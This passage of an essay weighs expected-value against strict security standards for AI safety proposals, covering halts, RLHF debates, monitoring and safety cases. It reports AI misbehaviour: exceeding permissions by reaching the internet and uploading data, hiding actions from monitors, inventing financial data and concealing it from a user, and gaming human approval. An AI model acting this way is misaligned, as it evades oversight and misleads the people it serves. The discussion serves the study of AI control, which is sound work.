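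However, most conversations with an AI give it no opportunity to cause a catastrophe. If one use in a million does, there will be 365,000 dangerous uses a year. At a failure rate of 10^−10, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.004% a year. That figure would rise quickly if developers gave AI agents more access to important systems.

Großmann's argument applies least well when the failure lies in the model itself. Suppose there is a 1% chance that training produces a misaligned model that can defeat every safeguard. The model is either misaligned or not, so using it a billion times a day doesn't turn that 1% into near-certainty. Developers do take a new risk each time they train another model, and across 50 models with independent 1% risks, the chance of at least one such failure is about 40%. If the models are so alike that either all of them are misaligned or none is, the chance stays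 at 1%, but a failure would then affect all 50, and developers couldn't rely on one model to catch another.

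## What the alternative is, and whether a flawed proposal can do harm

The running example compares the monitoring scheme's 15% risk of catastrophe with the 20% risk if developers build the same AI systems without it. Many critics compare the scheme with a different alternative. MIRI, which wants AI development to stop, would naturally compare it with a world where nobody builds the dangerous systems until somebody knows how to make them safe.

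An advocate and a critic can therefore agree that the scheme leaves a 15% risk and still disagree about whether to adopt it. The advocate compares that figure with the 20% risk if developers carry on without the scheme, while the critic compares it with the risk that would remain after a halt. Each comparison is incomplete because rejecting the scheme could lead to either outcome, and the verdict depends on how likely each one is.

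### How likely a halt would have to be

Suppose a halt would leave a 2% risk, because somebody might break it or people might resume too early. Suppose also that adopting the scheme rules a halt out, perhaps because governments conclude that developers have the problem in hand. Adoption then leaves a risk of 15%. If *h* is the probability that a halt follows rejection, the risk after rejection, in percent, is:

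**2h + 20(1 − h) = 20 − 18h**

Rejection is better if this is below 15:

**20 − 18h < 15, so h > 5 ÷ 18 ≈ 28%**

If rejecting the scheme has only a 10% chance of leading to a halt, rejection leaves an 18.2% risk and is a mistake. If the chance is 50%, the risk falls to 11%, and the critic is right to reject the scheme even though it works exactly as its advocates say.

The threshold is the number of percentage points of risk the scheme removes, divided by the number a halt would remove. It falls to about 6% if the scheme lowers the risk only to 19%. It rises to 50% if the halt would be short or incomplete and leave a 10% risk. If the halt would leave more than 15%, even a certain halt could not justify rejection.

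Pessimists need a much smaller chance of a halt to justify rejecting a scheme on expected-value grounds. MIRI's research leadership puts the baseline risk at 90% or more. At 90%, a scheme that multiplies the odds of success by about 1.42 lowers the risk by about 3.6 percentage points, while a halt would lower it by 88. A halt therefore needs only about a 4% chance of happening to match the scheme's expected benefit.

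The assumption that adoption rules out a halt is a strong one. If *a* is the probability of a halt after adoption, the risk after adoption is 15 − 13a, and rejection is better only if:

**h > (5 + 13a) ÷ 18**

| Chance of a halt after adoption | Chance needed after rejection | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 28 points |
| 20% | 42% | 22 points |
| 50% | 64% | 14 points |
| 80% | 86% | 6 points |

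In each row, rejection has to produce a halt in at least 28% of the futures where development would otherwise have continued.

If the scheme doesn't change the chance of a halt, adopting it is better however likely a halt is. With a 20% chance of a halt either way, the risk is 12.4% with the scheme and 16.4% without it. Expecting governments to halt AI development is therefore a reason to reject the scheme only if the scheme would make a halt less likely.

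### Shah and Ngo on engineering work

In December 2025, Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued about whether people can tell that imperfect safety work helps at all. They were commenting on the Google DeepMind interpretability team's post about giving up on complete reverse-engineering.

Ngo complained that a generation of safety researchers had acquired a "marginalist" mindset. He doubted that people make important discoveries by asking in advance what impact a project will have within ten years, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin working that way. He thought much of the field was no longer even trying to solve misalignment, and it looked to him as if everyone had given up. He cited Buck Shlegeris, who had written that he spent most of his time on measures that AI companies could take on a low budget.

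Shah replied that some people believe such measures can reduce the risk substantially, and that the vast majority of the world's progress happens this way. He listed several kinds of work that could prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring a model's written reasoning and limiting the damage a misaligned model can do. He accepted that people might not know beforehand whether the work had succeeded.

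Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist", because it lumped together work aimed mainly at political results and engineering work that does try to make models better aligned. He wanted more of what he called science-type work, which might explain something fundamental about intelligence. If such work succeeded, people would know it had succeeded before they had to rely on it. Ngo said he didn't use to care about this condition but had changed his mind. The condition resembles Yudkowsky's demand for a safety story, though Ngo is much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and puts the chance of doom below 50%.

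That figure surprised Shah. He had assumed that someone with so little faith in engineering would put the chance of success near the bottom of a logistic curve, because someone whose estimate is near the middle should think that many things help. Ngo agreed that his own combination of views was rare, and thought many people are pessimistic partly because they share his doubts about engineering.

Ngo thinks a contribution is "robustly positive" only if the person is trying to do something principled. He named agent foundations (the theoretical study of systems that pursue goals) and mechanistic interpretability as roughly the only two parts of AI safety that meet this standard. He couldn't tell whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), tests of dangerous abilities, or nearly all governance work was good, bad or neutral, even in expectation. He thinks engineering might still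 lower the risk, but that people would be "getting lucky", and that trying to get lucky can do damage.

Shah answered that almost any action might turn out to be harmful, even a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation. He claimed that engineering work as a whole still reduces expected risk substantially. He thought they disagreed about the facts if Ngo meant that nobody knows whether the work helps or harms, so its expected effect is zero. If Ngo instead meant that people should avoid actions that could backfire even when the expected effect is good, Shah thought they disagreed about decision theory.

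Ngo didn't choose between these readings. He suggested that he and Shah both thought no single technique makes reliable progress, but that he was more willing than Shah to say the same about a broad group of people working on such techniques. Shah said he would give any part of the field, or all of it, at least a 10% chance of making things worse. If Ngo meant only that by "unreliable", Shah agreed with him but was still confused about where they differed.

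A hypothetical case separates the two readings. Suppose a body of work has a 90% chance of lowering the risk by two percentage points and a 10% chance of raising it by two. The expected reduction is:

**0.90 × 2 − 0.10 × 2 = 1.6 percentage points**

Shah would support this work. If Ngo thinks the chances are closer to 50% each, the expected reduction is about zero and the two disagree about facts. If he accepts the 90% and still objects, they disagree about decision theory. His remark that much of the work may wash out "even in expectation" suggests that they disagree mostly about facts, although his reluctance to rely on luck suggests that they also disagree somewhat about decision theory.

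People may also prefer robustly positive work because they distrust the estimates. Researchers tend to overrate their own projects, so someone might reasonably refuse to act on a figure of 1.6 points when a modest error would reverse its sign. But this rule may exclude nearly everything. Another participant pointed out that open-ended curiosity, which Ngo wanted more of, had driven much of the AI progress that now worries people. Ngo replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field set this aside when it began to pursue measurable results with ever larger models. He admitted that this was an easy story to tell in hindsight.

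### How a flawed proposal can add risk

A proposal can leave people worse off by giving them false assurance. Suppose that without the monitoring scheme there is a 40% chance that developers would be worried enough to halt. The overall risk is then:

**0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 20% = 12.8%**

If the scheme reassures them all and they go ahead, the risk is 15%, an increase of 2.2 percentage points even though the monitor works as well as promised. The harm is greater if they also overrate the monitor and give the model wider permissions than they otherwise would.

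Safety work can also speed up AI development. A technique that makes a model do what its users ask makes the model easier to sell, and the revenue pays for more powerful models. People then have less time to prepare for them.

A third danger is that a proposal can displace better work. If a team builds a monitor that removes five points of risk when it could have built something that removes eight, risk stays three points higher than it needed to be. This loss is hard to see because the team, like Wentworth's imaginary Bob, has a successful project to report.

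The expected-value formula already covers these harms, but testing whether a monitor catches sabotage is much easier than finding out what a government would have done without the monitor.

### The dispute over human-feedback training

RLHF is the best-documented test of these worries. It began partly as safety research and became a standard part of commercial AI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020.

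He never expected a basic version of RLHF to be enough. People find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI's actions, and a model might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct. He wanted to develop methods that could overcome these problems, such as iterated amplification, but those methods also depend on learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to considered even the basic version impractical. The first step was to show that it worked. Researchers could then study how it failed instead of only predicting that it would.

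Critics in the comments focused on the concern that RLHF had sped up AI progress. One argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved, though he thought people would soon have noticed anyway. He saw only modest differences between two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained on highly rated examples and the other with RLHF.

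The argument became more useful once they compared numbers. The critic put total AI investment at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought forward advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the extra money went disproportionately to companies trying to build AGI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's wild guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought forward advanced AI by a few days.

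Whether those weeks matter depends on what people would have done with them. If an extra year of preparation would lower the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, four weeks would lower it by about 0.15 points and 16 weeks by about 0.6. A technique that lowered the risk by five points would easily make up for losing either amount of time, but one that lowered it by half a point would not make up for losing 16 weeks.

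Within weeks of the post, Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that became notorious for its hostility to users. The critic had read an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so its behavior was only weak evidence about what RLHF contributed.

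Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers had achieved nothing by working on it, and if companies wouldn't have, the researchers had done harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently has effects even if somebody else would eventually have done it. He added that a project with a harmful effect isn't necessarily harmful overall, because the harm has to be compared quantitatively with the benefits. His reply states the expected-value standard clearly, but it also means that he can't dismiss the lost weeks by saying that RLHF was inevitable, because if his work was useful for arriving early, it also made the harm arrive early.

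Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF wouldn't have gained much useful time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer, then realised their mistake and invested very quickly. He expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous kind, so he prefers slower growth from a higher starting point. A reader asked whether it wouldn't be better if people, on realising their mistake, collectively decided not to rush forward at all. Christiano, however, was comparing RLHF with a world where companies race ahead later.

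The critics had a more direct argument that RLHF could give false assurance. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* collects objections, including that RLHF rewards whatever makes people press the "approve" button, even if that means deceiving them. In an early experiment by Christiano and others, people judged from video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

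Christiano agreed that RLHF can hide problems, but not that it stops people from studying them. Researchers can still train a model without it, or let weak supervisors train a model and have stronger ones check the results. He also thought developers had many cruder ways to hide the same problems, so giving up RLHF wouldn't force them to look for a deeper solution. This is a good answer for researchers who know what to look for, but it is less reassuring about customers, managers and politicians, who mostly see the polished model.

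He was more willing to concede points about displacement. He wrote that if the whole approach of training AI on human evaluations can't work, that would be a powerful argument against RLHF research, because most of its benefits wouldn't be real. He also said he had made a serious mistake in expecting debate and similar methods to start working on much smaller models than they did, an error of about a factor of 100. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others for a while and worked on something they could test on small models. He considered this the best argument that RLHF research had achieved little.

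The argument that RLHF causes harm is therefore weaker than its critics claimed, at least on the numbers they were willing to defend. Its benefits are also uncertain, because they depend on whether the methods that build on it will work for much more capable systems. Christiano himself didn't think RLHF research was automatically good, and wanted researchers to say which important failure each project would help fix.

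### Whether stopping is a live option

A critic who rejects a proposal in the hope of a halt needs some reason to expect one. Leading AI companies did stop training for short periods in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources towards safety alongside its August pause.

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what the agents had found, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

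A critic could argue that the fixes ended the halt. The fixes didn't prove that training was safe. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this. Still, OpenAI had only described a temporary pause. If nobody had offered it better safeguards, it would most likely have paused for longer or restarted with worse ones, and neither is the lasting halt that leaves a 2% risk in the example.

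Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down in a September essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk made similar appeals. Two days later President Trump rejected the idea and told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Trump sees AI as a contest with China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive and thought major safety laws or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident.

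The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections made restrictions more likely, though how much more is unclear. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep* (2026) cites a poll in which 73% of Americans said technology companies hadn't done enough to prevent harm to society. A bill introduced in June would pause the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards, but it hasn't become law. One executive told NDTV that the data centres already under construction would keep new models coming through 2028. Trump didn't change his position after the elections. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

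On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would continue if he wasn't satisfied by January. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

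Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

Sceptics doubted that the delay amounted to much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one, and that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to the strategy behind the delay, in which Anthropic races to build powerful AI while trying to raise the industry's standards by example. He thinks that raising standards doesn't justify racing if even the best standards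 are badly inadequate.

These events suggest that companies will accept delays of weeks, but that a lasting halt would need a large political change. An outside critic who rejects one company's monitoring scheme is very unlikely to raise the chance of such a halt by 28 points. A campaign against relying on flawed safeguards in general might have more influence, but by the same reasoning its supporters would have to show that it makes a halt more likely, not only that the safeguards are flawed.

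The calculation changes for somebody who can block a model. In his November essay, Amodei proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Under such a law, a regulator who rejected the monitoring scheme would almost certainly stop the model that depended on it. Other countries might carry on, so suppose this halt would leave a 10% risk instead of 2%. That is still lower than the 15% risk of accepting the scheme, so the regulator should reject it.

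## How engineers and AI developers combine the two standards

A regulator who can block a model has to decide how much evidence to require before allowing it. Older industries have made similar decisions for decades. They use both standards, usually for different parts of the same system.

### Fraud that banks can afford

A former fraud-prevention consultant, commenting on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, asked whether lax security is a mistake at all. The commenter wrote that identity thieves probably have most people's card details, but few people know anyone who has lost more than $1,000, and banks can refund the money. A hundredfold rise in fraud would put a company out of business, but the commenter thought such a rise unlikely. Treating every vulnerability as dangerous might therefore suit someone designing a single program but not someone dividing up a bank's budget.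 Another reader sided with Schneier, arguing that someone who notices many small holes can't be sure they will stay small.

Coral allows a similar exception in the dialogue. She asks Amber whether the drones carry only a small part of the company's cash on any one day, whether the company could reimburse every customer if it lost everything in transit, and whether somebody checks paper receipts against the electronic records daily. Amber has to say no, but if a company could say yes, any loss would be limited and the company would find out within a day.

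Security engineers can also reduce how much of a system has to meet the stricter standard. Coral claims that everything an attacker can reach in a secure operating system must be robust. One commenter offered Qubes as a counterexample. Qubes is an operating system that runs programs in separate compartments, and to a first approximation, only the hypervisor, which keeps the compartments apart, has to be fully correct. A Qubes user can run an ordinary browser in one compartment and accept that hackers may break into it, as long as they can't reach the bank details in another.

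### How much protection is worth buying

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb worked out how much a firm should spend when it could survive a breach, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In their model, *v* is the probability that a breach occurs if the firm spends nothing more on security, given that somebody attacks. *S* is the probability after it spends an amount *z*, and *L* is the loss from a breach, multiplied by the chance of an attack. Then:

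**net benefit = (v − S) × L − z**

This has the same form as the expected-value formula for an alignment proposal. The firm should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar.

Suppose a firm is certain to be attacked, the attack has a 25% chance of succeeding, and a breach would cost $1 million. Suppose also that spending *z* dollars on security divides that chance by 1 + *z*/10,000. The best amount to spend is $40,000, which cuts the chance of a breach to 5% and the expected loss from $250,000 to $50,000. Spending another $10,000 would reduce the expected loss by only about $8,300, so the firm stops there and accepts the remaining 5% risk.

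Gordon and Loeb's main result is that, for two broad families of *S*, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without the spending. In the example, that ceiling is about $92,000. They also found that a firm may do best to spend little on its most vulnerable information if protecting it is too expensive. Coral's triage follows the same logic. Jan Willemson later constructed a case within their assumptions where a firm should spend up to half of the expected loss, so the ceiling isn't universal. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, so an AI developer can't use their result to decide how much to spend on preventing one.

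### Fixed rules and risk estimates in nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers have to plan for losses that no owner could reimburse, and they start from fixed design rules. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a reactor's emergency cooling system to work even if any single component fails, however unlikely that failure is.

To see what this rule leaves out, suppose that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and that one working pump is enough to keep the reactor cool. A plant with two pumps, each failing independently one time in ten, satisfies the rule. Its yearly chance of losing cooling is:

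**0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001**

A plant with a single pump that fails one time in 100,000 breaks the rule, even though its risk is a thousand times lower. The rule still makes sense because hardly anyone could prove that a pump is that reliable. An engineer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident of it.

Accidents can also involve several failures and human mistakes. Probabilistic risk assessment covers these by listing events that could start an accident, tracing what happens as each safety system works or fails, and adding up the probabilities of the sequences that end badly. The *Reactor Safety Study*, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, did this for American reactors in 1975. It found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break designers had concentrated on. Four years later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile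 Island, the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

The Commission now uses a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. A plant that meets it must still follow the design rules. Under guidance dating from 1998, an owner who wants to change a plant on the basis of a risk estimate should show that the change adds little risk and keeps adequate safety margins and enough defence in depth, so a low estimate alone doesn't justify removing a whole layer of protection.

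Engineers can also check their estimates against experience. By the end of 2011, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had destroyed or badly damaged five reactor cores in roughly 14,500 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide. That is a rate of about one core every 2,900 reactor-years, more than three times the American benchmark, though four of the five reactors were outside the United States.

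### How a safety case works

Feakins and colleagues note that safety-critical industries use safety cases to bring such evidence together, and AI developers are now borrowing the method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are "safe enough", meaning that they don't pose unacceptable risk. A safety case can therefore allow some risk while holding the argument that the risk is acceptable to a strict standard.

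In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, on a hypothetical AI model. The model's developer claims that deploying it "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

The developer divides this claim into smaller ones. One is that the model wouldn't make conventional cyberattacks easier, which people can test. Another is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack, which is much harder to test because nobody knows what those attacks would look like. The developer therefore argues that it would notice a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down.

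Those three times add up to seven days only if no time passes between the steps, so the developer has to state that assumption too. It also has to assume that seven days is soon enough. In the example, the developer argues that no new kind of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage in the week after its detection, and that an attack using AI wouldn't either. Writing down every assumption like this is close to what Coral means by a safety story.

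Next, people look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if true, would undermine a step of the argument. A defeater can contradict a claim directly, for instance if an attack went unnoticed for months. It can also cast doubt on the evidence, or on whether the evidence, even if sound, supports the claim. In the example, the developer has successfully rehearsed its emergency shutdown, but a critic doubts that executives would follow the same procedure if it would cost the company money.

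Barrett and colleagues want the developer's team to search the case for flaws first, then colleagues who didn't work on it, then outsiders. They compare this to a trial, where the defence and prosecution are biased in opposite directions. In one example they cite, outside reviewers found that a missile defence system might launch by accident.

Assurance 2.0 applies the security standard to the doubts that critics raise, called defeaters. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim. Strong support elsewhere in the argument doesn't make up for an unresolved defeater against a claim the argument needs.

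Barrett and colleagues would use expected value to decide which doubt, or defeater, to investigate first. They would consider how likely each one is to be true, how much it would damage the case and how much work it would take to settle. To estimate the probabilities, they had 50 copies of a small OpenAI model play experts from various fields and revise their forecasts over several rounds. The resulting estimates were a 67% chance that developers' incentives would discourage them from shutting a system down, and a 19% chance that models would scheme to get around fine-tuning. Repeated runs gave similar estimates, but copies of one model can easily share a mistake.

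Some small doubts will remain. The developer has to estimate how likely each one is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, then decide whether to accept the risk. This is expected-value reasoning with a limit on what is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails in their own example. The developer monitors for new kinds of attack because it can't predict them, but if it has doubts about the monitoring, it can't estimate the remaining risk without predicting those attacks.

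### A small safety case for the monitor

Suppose a company wants an AI model to write code for three months while a monitor checks everything it does. The company claims it would catch any sabotage before the damage became serious. A reviewer then finds a tool that lets the model run commands without leaving a record for the monitor. The company has to fix the tool or give up the claim, and it doesn't need to estimate how often the model would use the tool for sabotage to know this. It changes the tool to record every command.

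Another reviewer notices that the monitor is offline 0.1% of the time. The company thinks there is a 1% chance that the model will attempt sabotage once during the three months, and that an attempt the monitor missed would cost $1 million to repair. If the attempt comes at a random moment, the expected loss from these outages is:

**0.01 × 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $10**

A $5,000 backup monitor isn't worth buying if the model can't tell when the main monitor is offline, and the company can accept the outages as a residual risk. But if the model can tell, it can wait for an outage, which raises the expected loss to $10,000 and makes the backup worth buying. So before the company accepts a possible weakness as a residual risk, it needs to know whether the model could deliberately exploit it.

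### Why confidence is hard to add up

Executives would like a single figure for how likely a safety case is to be right. Barrett and colleagues tried two ways of calculating one for the seven-day claim, which depends on seven judgements. The first multiplies the confidence in each judgement, and the second adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. With illustrative figures of 60%, 90% and 80% for the main pieces of evidence, and further doubts about the assumptions, the first method gave about 20%. The second gave zero because the doubts added up to more than 100%.

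To reach 95% overall, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in all seven judgements:

**0.993^7 ≈ 0.95**

**1 − (7 × 0.007) ≈ 0.95**

Multiplying assumes that the judgements are independent. Barrett and colleagues say that adding up the doubts assumes this too, but adding gives a valid minimum however the judgements are related, so it is the worst-case version of the calculation.

Both methods penalise thoroughness, because adding another necessary claim that is slightly uncertain always lowers the figure. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise using the figures to compare arguments rather than to decide whether a system is safe. Practitioners are even more sceptical. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, only one of 19 liked such calculations, and 13 viewed them negatively.

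A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so 95% confidence in the argument, even if reliable, wouldn't mean a 5% chance of disaster. If a wrong argument led to disaster one time in ten, the risk would be 0.5%, which is still 50 times the US benchmark for the yearly risk of reactor core damage.

### What AI companies have adopted

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

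Some of OpenAI's guidelines work like the nuclear design rules. For example, the automated graders that reward a model shouldn't see its step-by-step reasoning. This rule blocks the failure path in the running example, however likely that path is. Other guidelines allow some imperfection. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds for blocking a run. They should also have a live monitor that catches as many misaligned actions as possible, alerts somebody on call and can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what people do with a model afterwards.

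By November, OpenAI had described a wider process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The process requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and keeps repeating the break-out tests it ran before resuming training in October. It cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason not to rely only on sandboxes, the closed environments that hold a model during training. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the protections together are "sufficient" for what the model can do and what it can access.

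That last judgement is about how much risk to accept. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* likewise forbids deploying a model with "High" capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, the same condition applies during development. In August 2026, OpenAI kept many of its Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. So the people who decide whether the evidence is sufficient are mostly part of the company that wants to use the model. Barrett and colleagues call for outside challengers because they expect a developer to reason towards the conclusion it wants.

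OpenAI has already had to decide which failures to accept. In July 2026, after taking an internal model offline for misaligned behaviour that earlier tests had missed, OpenAI built a new monitor that could pause a session and alert the user. It then replayed a small set of cases where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be of low severity. Someone applying the security standard would want to know why the monitor missed those actions, since the same gap might let through more severe ones.

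Zvi Mowshowitz made a related objection in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. He praised OpenAI for taking the model offline and publishing a candid account. He considers monitoring a fine extra layer, but not a lasting answer to models that keep trying to get around their restrictions. He thinks developers who only patch each failure are "sitting on a time bomb", but that they can learn from repeated failures if they look for the underlying problem.

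Anthropic's 2025 policy required a similar argument once its models reached a certain level of ability. The company would have to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the main risks from models with misaligned goals "to acceptable levels", as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*. In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial version for Claude Opus 4, its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The report concluded that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a catastrophe. It argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it wasn't capable enough to carry out complicated sabotage without getting caught.

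METR, an outside reviewer, agreed with the pilot report's overall rating but disputed some of its reasoning and evidence. Under Assurance 2.0, a disputed step that the argument needs would leave the conclusion unsupported. METR's verdict is closer to that of an expected-value assessor, who can judge a risk to be low for several reasons without accepting every step of one argument.

### Without failure statistics

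Banks know roughly how much fraud they suffer because they process so many payments. AI companies have started to publish their failures, but without the figures needed to calculate a rate. In September 2026 OpenAI released six reports of misbehaviour. In one, a model uploaded research data to the internet without permission so it could cite the file. In another, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI cautioned that the six cases didn't indicate how often such misbehaviour occurs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

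A single report like these can disprove a claim that models never hide missing data. But the reports don't help much with an expected-value calculation unless we know the total number of sessions, because six cases in a thousand sessions and six in a billion would justify very different responses.

Testing can supply some of the missing figures. After 30,000 representative tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. But if one failure could kill everybody, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 800,000 expected deaths per use, while one in 100 million would mean 80. The developer can't tell from these tests which rate is closer to the truth, so the expected-value assessor has to rely on an argument about how the system works.

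Serious nuclear accidents are also too rare to measure directly, so engineers measure how often parts such as pumps and valves fail. AI developers can do the same for the ordinary machinery around a model, by recording how often a monitor goes offline or holding drills to see how quickly staff respond to an alert. They have no comparable record of models attempting a takeover. A pump's past failure rate is also usually a good guide to the next pump of the same design. Tests of AI models are a weaker guide, because a model may behave better when it is being tested, and a new model may have abilities that none of the tested models had.

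The design rules carry over more easily because they don't need statistics. A developer can require that no single safeguard's failure leads to catastrophe, and check this by switching each safeguard off in a simulation. But the nuclear rule assumes that components don't fail on purpose, and a model that can work out how its safeguards operate might defeat two at once.

Developers can also create the conditions that make fraud tolerable. If a model can change only files that have backups, and somebody reviews the changes every day, most mistakes will be easy to reverse. OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping unalterable records of what agents do, much as Coral wanted paper receipts that didn't depend on the drones' software. For uses like these, a firm can reasonably accept a known rate of failure and spend its money where it prevents the most harm.

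None of this helps if a failure is permanent. A bank can tighten its controls after a bad month, and reactor operators changed their training and control rooms after Three Mile Island, an accident that ruined the reactor but released little radiation. If MIRI is right that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", AI developers won't be able to learn from such a failure.
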